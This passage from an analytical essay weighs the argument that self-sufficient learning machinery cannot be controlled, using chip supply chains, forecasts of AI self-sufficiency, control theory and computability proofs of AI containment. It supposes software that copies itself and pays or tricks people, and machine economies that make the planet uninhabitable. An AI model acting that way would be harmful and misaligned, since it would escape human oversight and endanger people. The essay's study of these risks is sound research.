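Freitas and Zachary also point out that people could run the factory from Earth, or live in it and help it reproduce. The world economy is already a self-reproducing system of the second kind. Ellen's definition would apply to it only if it could keep going without people.

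### From mine to fabrication plant

Chips are probably the hardest part to make. A chip begins as quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. A furnace uses carbon to strip out the oxygen, which leaves silicon about 99% pure. That is still far too impure for electronics, so a chemical plant combines it with chlorine, distils the result and turns it back into silicon with roughly one foreign atom in a billion. Another plant melts the purified silicon, draws out a single large crystal and saws it into wafers.

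In the fabrication plant, lithography machines use light to project the circuit pattern onto each wafer. Other machines etch the pattern and add new material. The plant repeats this process layer by layer, in hundreds of steps over several months. Other plants cut the wafers into chips, then test and package them.

Each step has its own suppliers. A chip fabrication plant needs very pure water, special gases, light-sensitive chemicals and a large, steady supply of electricity. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Each contains more than 100,000 parts, including chips, so making new chips requires existing ones.

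Lack of information is as much of an obstacle as lack of material. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, about how soon machines could manage all this alone. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could also rediscover it by trial and error.

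### Hard cases

Ellen's definition of a self-sufficient learning machine includes any corporation or economy that has automated its entire chain of production and operation. A firm that replaced all its staff but bought chips and electricity from suppliers run by people would not qualify. The machine has to include the whole supply chain, so the smallest possible one may be close to a complete industrial economy.

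A data centre that still needs technicians falls outside the definition. Replacing the technicians with robots would not change this, because the data centre would still not make its own chips.

Some software could copy itself onto rented computers, as computer viruses already copy themselves between machines. Ellen calls this trivial replication. Much like the robot with the fuse, such software depends on people, who built the computers and keep them running. It could do great harm, and might pay or trick people into building what it needs. But as long as it needs people, the argument about self-sufficient machinery does not apply to it.

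A reader of Ellen's 2025 essay proposed a central controller whose goals never change. It would have many backup copies and would direct machines that adapt but are not autonomous. The system as a whole would still maintain itself and learn, so the definition covers it. The dispute is over whether the controller could keep the rest of the system in check.

**Bioengineered workers.** Living creatures bred to do the work of robots are not machinery, because they are soft, organic and related to us. Machinery that relied on them would not be self-sufficient. Organisms with an altered chemistry fall between these creatures and machinery. Ellen says he restricted the 2025 essay to hard parts because that makes the reasoning cleaner, and that much of the argument would also apply to mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Extending the argument this way makes the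 claim broader but weaker, because facts about silicon do not carry over to every other material.

**Uploaded human minds.** The economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy of scanned human brains running on computers. In the comments under *The Control Problem*, Ellen counts a self-sustaining market of these uploads as a self-sufficient learning machine. A single upload on a server that people maintain would not count. Hanson expects the humans who invested in such a market to prosper, while Landry expects it to stop trading with them and eventually make the planet uninhabitable for them. This is perhaps the argument's boldest application, since the uploads could start with entirely human values.

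### How far present systems are from self-sufficiency

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed almost the same concept as a milestone for forecasters, to replace the vague term AGI. A population of AI systems, with its chips, robots and power plants, is self-sufficient if it could make more copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. Today's systems would fail this test quickly. In the debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that keeping the current AI population running takes tens of millions of people.

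Software is the most advanced part. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, matched industry experts on GDPval, a test of realistic office tasks. Yet the economic effects remained small. Doing separate tasks well is different from keeping a whole sector going. Cotra calls the threshold for the second "adequacy", which a sector reaches when machines alone could produce anything at all, however slowly. In a 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that no major sector had ever reached it. Farming, for example, still needs people to keep its tractors working.

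She thought AI research was close to that threshold and would reach it within a couple of years, though agents left entirely alone would probably get stuck within weeks. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project also reported that one of its forecasters had moved a median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

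Robots are much further behind. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of these robots couldn't do much useful work, and customers bought them mainly for research or marketing. The world's supply of precision gearboxes would currently limit production to about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, plus 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories.

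Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about robot bodies. Cotra thinks humanoid robots lack good enough minds, which are improving fast. Lee thinks they also lack good hands, and that a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week can't replace a worker who lasts thirty years. Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI could avoid most of these problems by designing tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Ellen does not expect fully autonomous AI in the next few years, because getting machines to work without people takes a lot of tinkering.

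Lee has seen delivery robots and driverless cars arrive late, which is a good reason to doubt the ten-year forecast. But a median of fifty years still means an even chance by about 2076, within the lifetime of many people alive now.

### Whether anyone has to set out to build it

A self-sufficient machine economy could appear without anyone wanting one. A mining company automates its trucks, a chip maker automates its night shift, and a power company automates its repairs, each to save money or expand faster. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI companies, chip plants and their equipment makers will race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

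Economics could also stop machines just short of full self-sufficiency. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a factory where robots would build robots, with 100 supervisors. Freitas and Zachary reported that it planned to quadruple output within five years while only doubling the staff. This would save a lot of labour but still require people. Lee expects the same pattern across the economy, with machines doing 95–99% of a job and a person doing the rest, because a simple robot plus a human is cheaper than a robot that can do everything. Ellen reports a stronger version from Igor Krawczuk, who argues that fully autonomous AI may never come about because the supply chains would cost too much, owners can't lay off machines in a downturn, and people adapt to surprises and look after themselves outside work. These arguments resemble NASA's finding that the last few percent of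 closure cost the most.

But they show only that firms would keep people on, and the definition depends on whether the machinery could run without them. If companies built enough general-purpose robots for other reasons, those robots might be able to take over the remaining jobs even while people did them more cheaply. The economy would then be self-sufficient without anyone having decided that it should be. Cotra expects a period in which robots are everywhere, people still do scattered tasks throughout the chip and power industries, and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them.

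## How much control is possible and how much is needed

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that academics, AI companies and governments now widely discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Landry and Ellen make the stronger claim that nobody and nothing could have enough control over self-sufficient learning machinery in the first place. Step 5 of their argument compares how much control is possible with how much is needed. Control theory can quantify both for simple systems.

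### What control means

Brcic and Yampolskiy define control as one system's ability to influence another so that it ends up in the states the first one wants, where a system can be any part of the universe. In symbols, let x_t be the state of the world at time t, u_t the controller's action, and w_t any disturbance that the controller did not cause. The next state is

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)

where f stands for the way the world works. The controller has to choose each u_t on the basis of what it has observed so far, and keep x_t inside a target set G. In Landry and Ellen's argument, G contains the states in which humans can survive. Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, sets the period at forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice, which is longer than the decades to centuries he gave in *The Control Problem*.

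Brcic and Yampolskiy distinguish control from safety, because a driver in full control of a car can still drive it off a cliff. They also distinguish stability, a tendency to return to the wanted states after a disturbance, from robustness, which means never leaving them. Stability is not enough if a disturbance could cause extinction, because extinction is irreversible.

A controller can meet the definition without determining everything that happens. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of states, all inside G, that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 °C and 25 °C qualifies, although it does not control where each air molecule goes. Dakara, a commenter under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, points out that on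 a strict enough definition nobody controls even a chair in their bedroom, since a burglar might be moving it.

### The five-part loop

In *The Control Problem*, Ellen argues that controlling AI in practice means repeating five operations: detect, model, simulate, compare and correct. Suppose self-sufficient machinery runs a chip plant upstream of a town that drinks the river water, and the plant starts using a new solvent.

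Sensors in the outflow pipe detect the solvent, but sunlight turns some of it into a second compound a few kilometres downstream, where there are no sensors. Ellen doubts that local sensors can pick up effects that spread this way. Noise also hides weak signals, and compressing sensor data for storage loses detail.

The machinery then models how the chemicals move through the river, the waterworks and the human body. Ellen suspects that the machinery's interactions with society and ecosystems are too complex for any model that fits inside it. The model would also have to cover the machinery's future behaviour, including code it will learn from inputs it has not yet received.

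Next, the machinery simulates what different rates of discharge would do. A flood next spring could stir up contaminated mud, but no one can forecast that flood a year ahead because small errors in predicting the weather grow too fast. Some processes may also have no computational shortcut, in which case the simulation might run no faster than the river.

It compares the predicted concentrations with a safe limit and weighs the risk to the town against other effects, such as the extra electricity a cleaner process would use. Ellen asks how machinery could measure so many different effects on common scales. He likens the choice to the knapsack problem, a packing puzzle for which no known method finds the best answer quickly in every case.

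Finally, the machinery closes a valve or adds a filter to correct the problem. This comes too late to stop the solvent that is already in the river, and it acts in only one place, although the effect has spread to many.

Ellen presents most of these limits as questions for academics and does not prove them. Some are weaker than they look. The knapsack problem, for example, is hard only if the answer must be the best possible, and fast methods get within 1% of that. A controller that has to keep people alive does not need the best possible answer.

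He also argues that the gaps multiply. If each of the five operations handles 90% of the dangerous effects, and the failures are independent, one pass through the loop handles 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But the loop repeats, and if every pass had the same independent chance of success, only about 1% of the effects would remain unhandled after five passes. The worry is more serious for effects that the loop misses for the same reason every time. If no sensor responds to the second compound, every pass will miss it, perhaps until people in the town fall ill.

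### Why alignment needs a loop

Ellen argues that giving a machine the right values does not remove the need for control, because values supply only the standard used in the comparison. A machine built to protect the town still has to find out whether the solvent is harming anyone, and then do something about it. Any method of alignment must therefore run as a control loop, so any general limit on control also limits alignment.

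This seems right for machinery that pursues outcomes in a changing world, but some safe outcomes need very little feedback. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom without a sensor, and a factory that uses no toxic solvent doesn't need to track any. In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo considers the objection that an aligned AI might settle into a good world as the ball settles in the bowl, and replies that selection would pull the AI elsewhere more strongly. Bowls also wear out, and self-maintaining machinery would have to replace its own, but checking a bowl for cracks takes far less work than steering the ball.

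### Requisite variety and good regulators

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety in 1956. Suppose a disturbance can take D forms, a controller has R possible responses, and, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the controller cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R, because each outcome can arise from at most one disturbance per response, and so from at most R disturbances.

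If the river might contain any of twelve contaminants and the waterworks has four treatments, the tap water will have at least three possible residues. To guarantee a single result, the waterworks would need twelve treatments. In terms of entropy H, which measures uncertainty in bits, the law is H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses).

The law describes the best case. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that its proof assumes perfect information and infinite speed, so real controllers do worse. They also list a related result about information. In its exact form, the result is that each bit a controller observes lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed without observing anything.

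Neither result requires a controller to match the complexity of the whole world. If all three residues are harmless, four treatments are enough. The law also assumes that different disturbances have different effects, which barriers can make false. For example, a roof keeps out rain, hail and snow without a separate response to each.

Ellen cites the good regulator theorem as a possible limit on modelling. Roger Conant and Ashby published it in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", a title that overstates what they proved. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the theorem covers only regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible and are also as simple as possible. For each of these, the system's state determines the regulator's action.

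That is a very simple model. A thermostat's h maps every temperature below 19 °C to "on" and every other temperature to "off". Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem concerns optimal control and does not establish what merely sufficient control requires. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

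Virgo and colleagues proved a broader version. Whenever an agent regulates something successfully, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that it updates as inputs arrive. But these beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. The theorem gives Ellen little help because a controller can succeed with a model far simpler than the world.

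### How many bits control takes

The data-rate theorem gives an exact minimum for the information a controller needs. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, studied a quantity X that grows by a factor a at each step:

X_{n+1} = a·X_n + Z_n − U_n

Here Z_n is a random disturbance and U_n is the correction. At each step the controller receives one of M possible messages about X, or log₂ M bits. Kostina and colleagues showed that the smallest M that keeps X in bounds is ⌊a⌋ + 1, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down to a whole number.

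Suppose X quadruples at each step, so a = 4, and each disturbance lies between −1 and 1. If X is somewhere between −C and C, a message can divide that range into M equal parts and identify the part that contains X. The controller then corrects for the midpoint of that part. The remaining uncertainty is C/M on either side, which quadruples before the next message, and the disturbance adds up to 1 more:

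C_next = (4/M)·C + 1

The results differ sharply on either side of two bits, starting from C = 100:

| Messages per step | Bits per step | C after ten steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.58 | 1,826 | Grows exponentially |
| 4 | 2 | 110 | Grows without limit |
| 5 | 2.32 | 15.2 | Settles at 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.1 | Settles at 2 |

With four messages, the information exactly offsets the growth, and the disturbances accumulate. Dividing the range unevenly would not help, because at least one part would be larger than before and X might be in it. A cleverer controller with the same messages could not do better in the worst case. This is the kind of limit Landry and Ellen have in mind, one that intelligence cannot overcome, but adding one message is enough to overcome it here.

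*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general minimum rate of information needed to control several quantities at once in a linear system without noise. This minimum is the sum of the logarithms of the unstable quantities' growth factors. Quantities that settle down by themselves add nothing, so a machine with a million self-correcting parts and three quantities that double at each step needs only a little more than three bits per step. The need for control therefore depends on how many quantities are unstable and how fast they grow, and an extremely complex system can need little control.

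Researchers have extended the theorem in several ways. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) covers systems whose parameters the controller does not know exactly, and *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy that works when the growth factor varies randomly without an upper limit. However, no single formula covers nonlinear systems, where staying near a point, staying within a region and recovering from anywhere are separate problems.

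The theorem is also less reassuring about safety than about stability. Kostina and colleagues allow for delayed messages, but with a = 4 and a delay of three steps, a shock of size 1 grows to 64 before the first correction. "In bounds" means only that the average size of X stays finite. If disturbances have no upper limit, one will eventually be large enough to push X past any barrier. The controller then searches ever wider ranges until it finds X and brings it back, but this doesn't help if humans have already died.

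Unreliable messages make large excursions more common. According to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, if the channel can never rule out errors completely, the chance that X exceeds some size m can at best fall as a power of m. For example, an excursion ten times as large might be only a hundred times rarer. Whether such chances make a catastrophe inevitable over centuries depends on how often they arise and whether failures are independent.

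### Forecasting chaos and steering it

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its present state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1. An initial error of one thousandth gives about ten days of useful forecast, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more. A forecast a year ahead would need an initial error of about 10⁻¹¹⁰, a precision no superintelligence could achieve in measuring anything.

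Control requires much less than long-range forecasting. If the controller measures and corrects the system every day, its forecasts only have to be accurate until the next correction.

In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to hold a chaotic system steady with very small pushes. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many patterns that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them, but all of them are unstable. The researchers' method is to pick one pattern, wait until the system happens to come close to it, and then make small adjustments at each step to keep the system there.

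The idea works even in a one-line equation:

x_{n+1} = r·x_n·(1 − x_n)

With r = 3.9, x varies chaotically between 0 and 1. If x is exactly at one value, about 0.7436, it stays there, but any small deviation d from that value becomes about −1.9d at the next step. The controller can change r slightly. Near 0.7436, the next deviation is about −1.9d + 0.19 × (change in r), so raising r by 10d almost cancels the deviation. If x is 0.01 too high and the controller does nothing, the next deviation is about −0.019. If the controller raises r to just under 4, it is about −0.0009, and later corrections can be much smaller.

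The sensitivity that ruins forecasts helps the controller here, because small pushes also have large effects. By the data-rate theorem, the controller needs log₂ 1.9 bits of information per step, or slightly less than one bit. The same year, William Ditto and colleagues used the method in the laboratory to control a ribbon of magnetic metal that bent chaotically in a changing magnetic field.

The method works only if the controller has frequent measurements, a good model of what happens near the chosen pattern, and a setting it can adjust. Even then, the controller may have to wait a long time for the system to come close to that pattern, and a large disturbance can push it away again.

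### A gas, three bodies and the world

Petillo defends step 5 by contrasting two physical systems. Molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is predictable. Three bodies orbiting one another are easy to simulate, but tiny errors in the model grow until the simulated paths no longer resemble the real ones. Petillo asks which system the world is more like. If it is more like the three bodies, an AI could not model the world well enough to control the effects of its own actions.

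The contrast holds for prediction, but a three-body system can still be controlled. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth where the gravity of the Sun and the Earth leaves it in an unstable balance. It would drift away within months if left alone, so engineers fire its thrusters briefly every few weeks to hold it in place. They don't need to predict where it would go over the next century without these corrections.

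*The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian* (Petillo, 2024) compares a self-sufficient AI to a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who steers history with mathematical models and nudges. Petillo argues that in the real world, no nudge would be precise enough to keep events on a predictable course, and stronger interventions would have even greater unintended consequences.

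Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that this is false as a general claim about chaotic systems, but it might still be true of the world as a whole. Engineers know the telescope's equations of motion, can measure its position, and can push it directly. Nobody has equations for an industrial economy that keeps reinventing itself, and it might have thousands of unstable quantities, some of them unmeasured. These claims about the economy need their own evidence, because they do not follow from chaos alone.

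Petillo also conflates prediction and control elsewhere, writing of a learning AI that "If it is evolving, then it cannot be predicted/controlled." An evolving AI often cannot be predicted, but it does not follow that it cannot be controlled. Farmers, for example, keep crops alive through weather they could not have forecast at planting time.

### What step 5 has to show

Steps 1 and 2, on the limits of every controller and the unforeseen effects of self-modifying machinery, hold up well even for a superintelligence. But an unforeseen effect may still be correctable, so a sceptic can accept both steps and reject step 5.

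In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo suggests that sceptics are thinking of the wrong kind of control. Aircraft engineers are good at preventing crashes because they understand the whole problem and pursue one goal within it. Petillo calls this wide-to-narrow control. Controlling all of aviation's effects on society and the environment is narrow-to-wide control, which is much harder because a complete model would have to include the whole world and the machine that runs the model. Even the boundary between relevant and irrelevant details may be very complex.

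Ellen similarly distinguishes the local control that users want from a product from the comprehensive, automated control that would keep a technology safe worldwide. They are right that success at local control is weak evidence about comprehensive control. But Petillo also says that engineers have made comparatively little effort to control the wider effects of jets, so aviation's record may reflect this lack of effort more than any impossibility.

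Petillo later offered a formula for the dilemma:

y = x^a − x^b

Here x is the AI's capability, a is how fast the power of its control system scales, and b is how fast the things it has to control scale. A positive y means the AI is good for the world. If b is greater than a, y is positive only when x is below 1, and it falls further below zero as x rises above 1. With a = 1 and b = 2, for example, an AI with capability 10 has a y of 10 − 100 = −90. Petillo adds the premise that an AI with x below 1 is too weak to prevent disaster, for instance by stopping others from building dangerous AI.

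The formula sets out the dispute clearly, but it includes an unstated assumption about where the two curves cross. Suppose the control system starts with an advantage K, so that y = K·x^a − x^b. With a = 1 and b = 2, control is sufficient up to x = K. If K is 1,000, control would be sufficient for an AI up to a thousand times as capable as Petillo's formula allows. Establishing step 5 therefore requires knowing the size of the advantage as well as the two rates. Petillo says the claim about rates depends on complicated mathematics from control theory, has not yet justified it, and is not sure what a proof would look like.

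The best reason to expect b to exceed a is that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might interact unexpectedly. But engineers divide systems into modules to limit these interactions. A hundred modules of ten parts each have 4,500 pairs of parts within modules and 4,950 pairs of modules, or 9,450 pairs in total. Ellen can reply that heat, vibration and chemicals cross the boundaries engineers draw. That is true, but by the data-rate theorem, only interactions whose effects keep growing unless corrected add to the control needed.

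Landry calls the gap an inequality problem, in which the control system's power has to grow faster than that of the AI it controls. He also holds that control becomes impossible above some level of complexity, and compares an aligned superintelligence to a nuclear bomb that has to contain its own explosion. The comparison assumes the conclusion. A nuclear power station uses the same chain reaction and contains it for decades, because a small fraction of the neutrons appear seconds late, which slows the reaction enough for control rods to work. Whether control works depends on how fast the process grows and how fast the controller responds.

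Petillo describes the gap as a difference in kind, and control theory does contain such differences. A controller cannot stabilise an unstable quantity that affects no sensor or that no actuator can influence, however high its data rate or intelligence. For example, a thermostat wired to the wrong room will fail no matter how good its program is. Landry and Ellen's argument would be much stronger if they could show that every self-sufficient machine must have at least one such quantity, and that its instability leads to deadly outcomes.

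Ellen's definitions have moved in this direction. *Fundamental Controllability Limits* describes dynamics that are "impossible to control", while its July 2025 successor, the reference page *Limits to Control*, describes dynamics that "cannot be sufficiently controlled". The later version requires some of the states the machinery explores to be both unsafe and beyond a fundamental limit. This is the right thing to prove, but defining such states does not show that they exist in every design.

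A proof of step 5 would have to show that, for every design, the minimum control needed exceeds the maximum control available, with both measured in the same units. Using the data-rate theorem, this could mean counting the dangerous quantities that the machinery destabilises, measuring how fast they grow, and comparing the total with the information its controllers can gather and act on in time. Both amounts depend on the design, since a larger machine economy creates more side effects but also has more sensors and computers. Landry also appeals to theorems that limit what one program can determine about another by a general method.

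### Simplifying the system

A controller can also reduce the control it needs. The chip plant could keep its solvents in sealed tanks, use only twenty well-tested chemicals, or move to a desert. Dakara argues that if complexity grows faster than control, a superintelligence that cared about humans would notice and respond. It could stop making itself more intelligent, merge its subsystems, or give up modifying itself. It might also help humanity for twenty years and then destroy itself, so its controls would only have to last that long.

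Landry doubts that a complex learning machine could work without subsystems, and any of these might come to preserve itself. Dakara answers that a person who jumps off a cliff takes both arms along. This example shows that parts can share one fate, but not that they will always act together. Cancer cells, for instance, harm the body they belong to.

Ellen's better reply is that the machinery has to keep changing, because its surroundings change, its parts wear out, and a machine that stopped learning would no longer meet his definition. This limits how simple and inactive the machinery can be. But machinery that changed one process a year, after long testing, would still be learning, and nobody has shown that a controller couldn't handle such slow change.

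Petillo's main objection is that limited AI would be useless. People want advanced AI for large tasks, which require a certain amount of capability and therefore complexity. An AI that restrained itself, perhaps by leaving some essential jobs to humans, would also lose out to an unrestrained AI that someone else built. If it tried to prevent that by force, it would have to engage in the large-scale activity it was trying to avoid.

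Petillo's objection may well be true, but it changes the claim. Step 5 is supposed to apply to "any system of any type", including cautious machinery with no rivals, while the objection applies to machinery that has to be powerful enough to compete. The pressure to compete comes from other developers, so an enforced international ban on unrestrained systems would remove much of it without any advance in control theory.

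## Proofs from the theory of computation

Several writers have tried to prove that advanced AI is uncontrollable, starting from the idea that nobody can promise a program will do no harm if its behavior can't be predicted. Their proofs need no premises about silicon or selection, and most of them build on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a program could check each even number from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is false. A method for determining whether any given program stops would settle this conjecture, and many others, without any number theory.

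Turing proved that no such method exists. Suppose a program H could take any program p and any input x, and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether p stops on x. A program is a piece of text, so it can also serve as an input, even to itself. A programmer could then use H to write a program D, which takes a program p and does the following:

- If H's answer is that p stops when run on its own text, D runs forever.
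- If H's answer is that p does not stop, D stops.

If D stops when run on its own text, H must have output "runs forever". If D runs forever, H must have output "stops". H is wrong either way, so no program can always correctly determine whether a program will stop on a given input.

Running a program for long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but can never show that it will run forever. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* applies this asymmetry to a gatekeeper who decides whether programs written by an AI may run. If the rule is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden operation, the gatekeeper can catch every violation by running the program for long enough, but no method eventually clears every safe program. If the rule is that every request must eventually get an answer, no method catches every violation either, because a program that never answers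 looks just like a slow one.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that this limit extends beyond stopping. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have the property while others don't, then no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check.

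*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose the property is that a program outputs the word "fire" for at least one input. A program that runs forever without any output lacks this property. Take a program g that has it. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, write a new program that first runs p on x, without showing the result, and then runs g. If p stops, the new program behaves exactly like g and has the property. If p runs forever, the new program never reaches g and lacks the property. A test for the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

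Nothing in this proof depends on the word "fire". Any precise definition of safe behaviour would do, as long as some programs meet it and others don't. (If the program with no output counts as safe, g has to be an unsafe program, and the rest of the proof is the same.)

### Whether a program will harm humans

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to harm. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether running program R on input D will harm humans, and a controller that lets R run only if it won't harm them. The test must not hurt anyone either, so it must predict harm in isolation from the outside world.

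The proof uses one constructed program:

HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I, then run HarmHumans()

Here T is any program, I is any input, and HarmHumans() is a routine that harms people and finishes in a finite time. Running T harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T stops on I. If Harm worked for every program and input, it would solve the halting problem, so no such program can exist.

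This is correct, but the theorem is about all programs, and a superintelligence would be one particular program. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that nobody can compute whether it will do harm.

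The assumption is not enough for that conclusion, because a machine may be able to simulate every program without any result leading it to act harmfully. If a machine harms nobody, a test that always returns "safe" is right about it. To know that the test is right, people would need a proof about that particular machine, and a theorem about all machines doesn't rule out such a proof.

The preprint argued that containment is impossible, while the journal version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes the more modest claim that "total containment" is impossible. It also concedes, in a new paragraph on approximate solutions, that the error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful could be arbitrarily small, though never zero. Ellen's standard allows some risk, so an arbitrarily small error rate would be good news, at least for a single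 decision.

Both versions use busy beavers to illustrate the difficulty. A busy beaver is the program of a given size, in a very simple language, that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 programs of size five were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Larger sizes need new ideas, and no finite set of ideas will be enough for every size. Many cases of a problem can still be solvable even if no general method solves them all.

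### The order to disobey

In his own proof, Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond when a passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has worked out that exercise would do them good.

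Yampolskiy concludes that explicit control of an AI cannot be complete. His proof uses the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required and so has obeyed. Either way, it does not simply follow the order.

Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the same proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to people's attempts to control themselves. They call this counter-intuitive, ask for a better definition of explicit control, and leave the status of the other three types of control open. Their remark suggests that the proof's standard for control is wrong. A soldier can't carry out the order "Disobey!" either, but armies still function. The paradox rules out an agent that obeys every order that can be put into words, and nobody needs such an agent. The car only needs to stay in its lane and reply that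 the order makes no sense.

For the other types, Yampolskiy offers arguments rather than theorems. Under delegated control, he criticizes an old proposal by Yudkowsky that the AI do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy objects that this improved humanity would not be us and might, for example, come to believe that nobody should have children. He concludes that humanity "is either protected or respected, but not both," and treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

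He may be right that people can't both hand over their decisions and keep them. But he also says that losing control to an AI doesn't necessarily mean existential risk. Landry and Ellen's standard is survival, and an AI that made every decision while keeping people alive would meet it. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* similarly defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. But people manage to live safely with dogs and rivers without being able to fully predict them.

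Yampolskiy also quotes a short proof that nobody can control all the advanced AI in the world. Someone could take an AI with proven safety features, strip them out, and distribute so many copies that no one could recall them. This could certainly happen, but whether it does depends on who can get the program and the computers to run it, which is not a question about the theory of computation.

### Safety, trust and general intelligence

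The proof by Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, sounds more alarming. They show that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent all at once. Everything depends on their definitions. An AI system takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know". The other terms are as follows:

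- **Safety:** the system never makes a false claim, so for every instance it either answers correctly or abstains.
- **Trust:** the assumption that the system is safe.
- **AGI:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system can also solve that instance with some non-zero probability.

Panigrahy and Sharan's first task is to decide whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. In the simplest version of the proof, the system A is deterministic and always finishes. They write a program, G, that submits its own text to A. G runs forever if A outputs "well-behaved" and stops immediately otherwise.

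If A output "well-behaved" for G, the answer would be false, so a safe A never gives it. G therefore always stops, which makes it well-behaved. A human who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G is well-behaved, but A can never give that answer. Since a human can solve a problem that A can't, A is not an AGI.

The human can give the answer here only because G consults A rather than the human. If G consulted the human, the human couldn't answer but A could. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, because someone can write a new G that consults the retrained system.

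They also prove versions that are harder to dismiss as puzzles about infinity. For any time limit T, some program has a short proof that it doesn't stop within T steps, yet a safe and trusted system A must answer "don't know" about it unless A itself runs for nearly T steps. Another version lets the system give probabilities that only have to be within 0.25 of the truth. If such a system always finishes, it still abstains on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99.

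The theorems are sound, but they have little bearing on the control problem. "Safe" here means truthful, so a system that accurately explained how to make nerve gas would count as safe, while a harmless robot that once reported a wrong parts count would not. The definition of AGI is also very demanding, since a single failure on a program written to make the system fail disqualifies it. Machinery that ran the whole economy but abstained on that program would not be an AGI in this sense, but would still be self-sufficient. Panigrahy and Sharan note that their results concern the worst case, and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

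### A checker that may refuse

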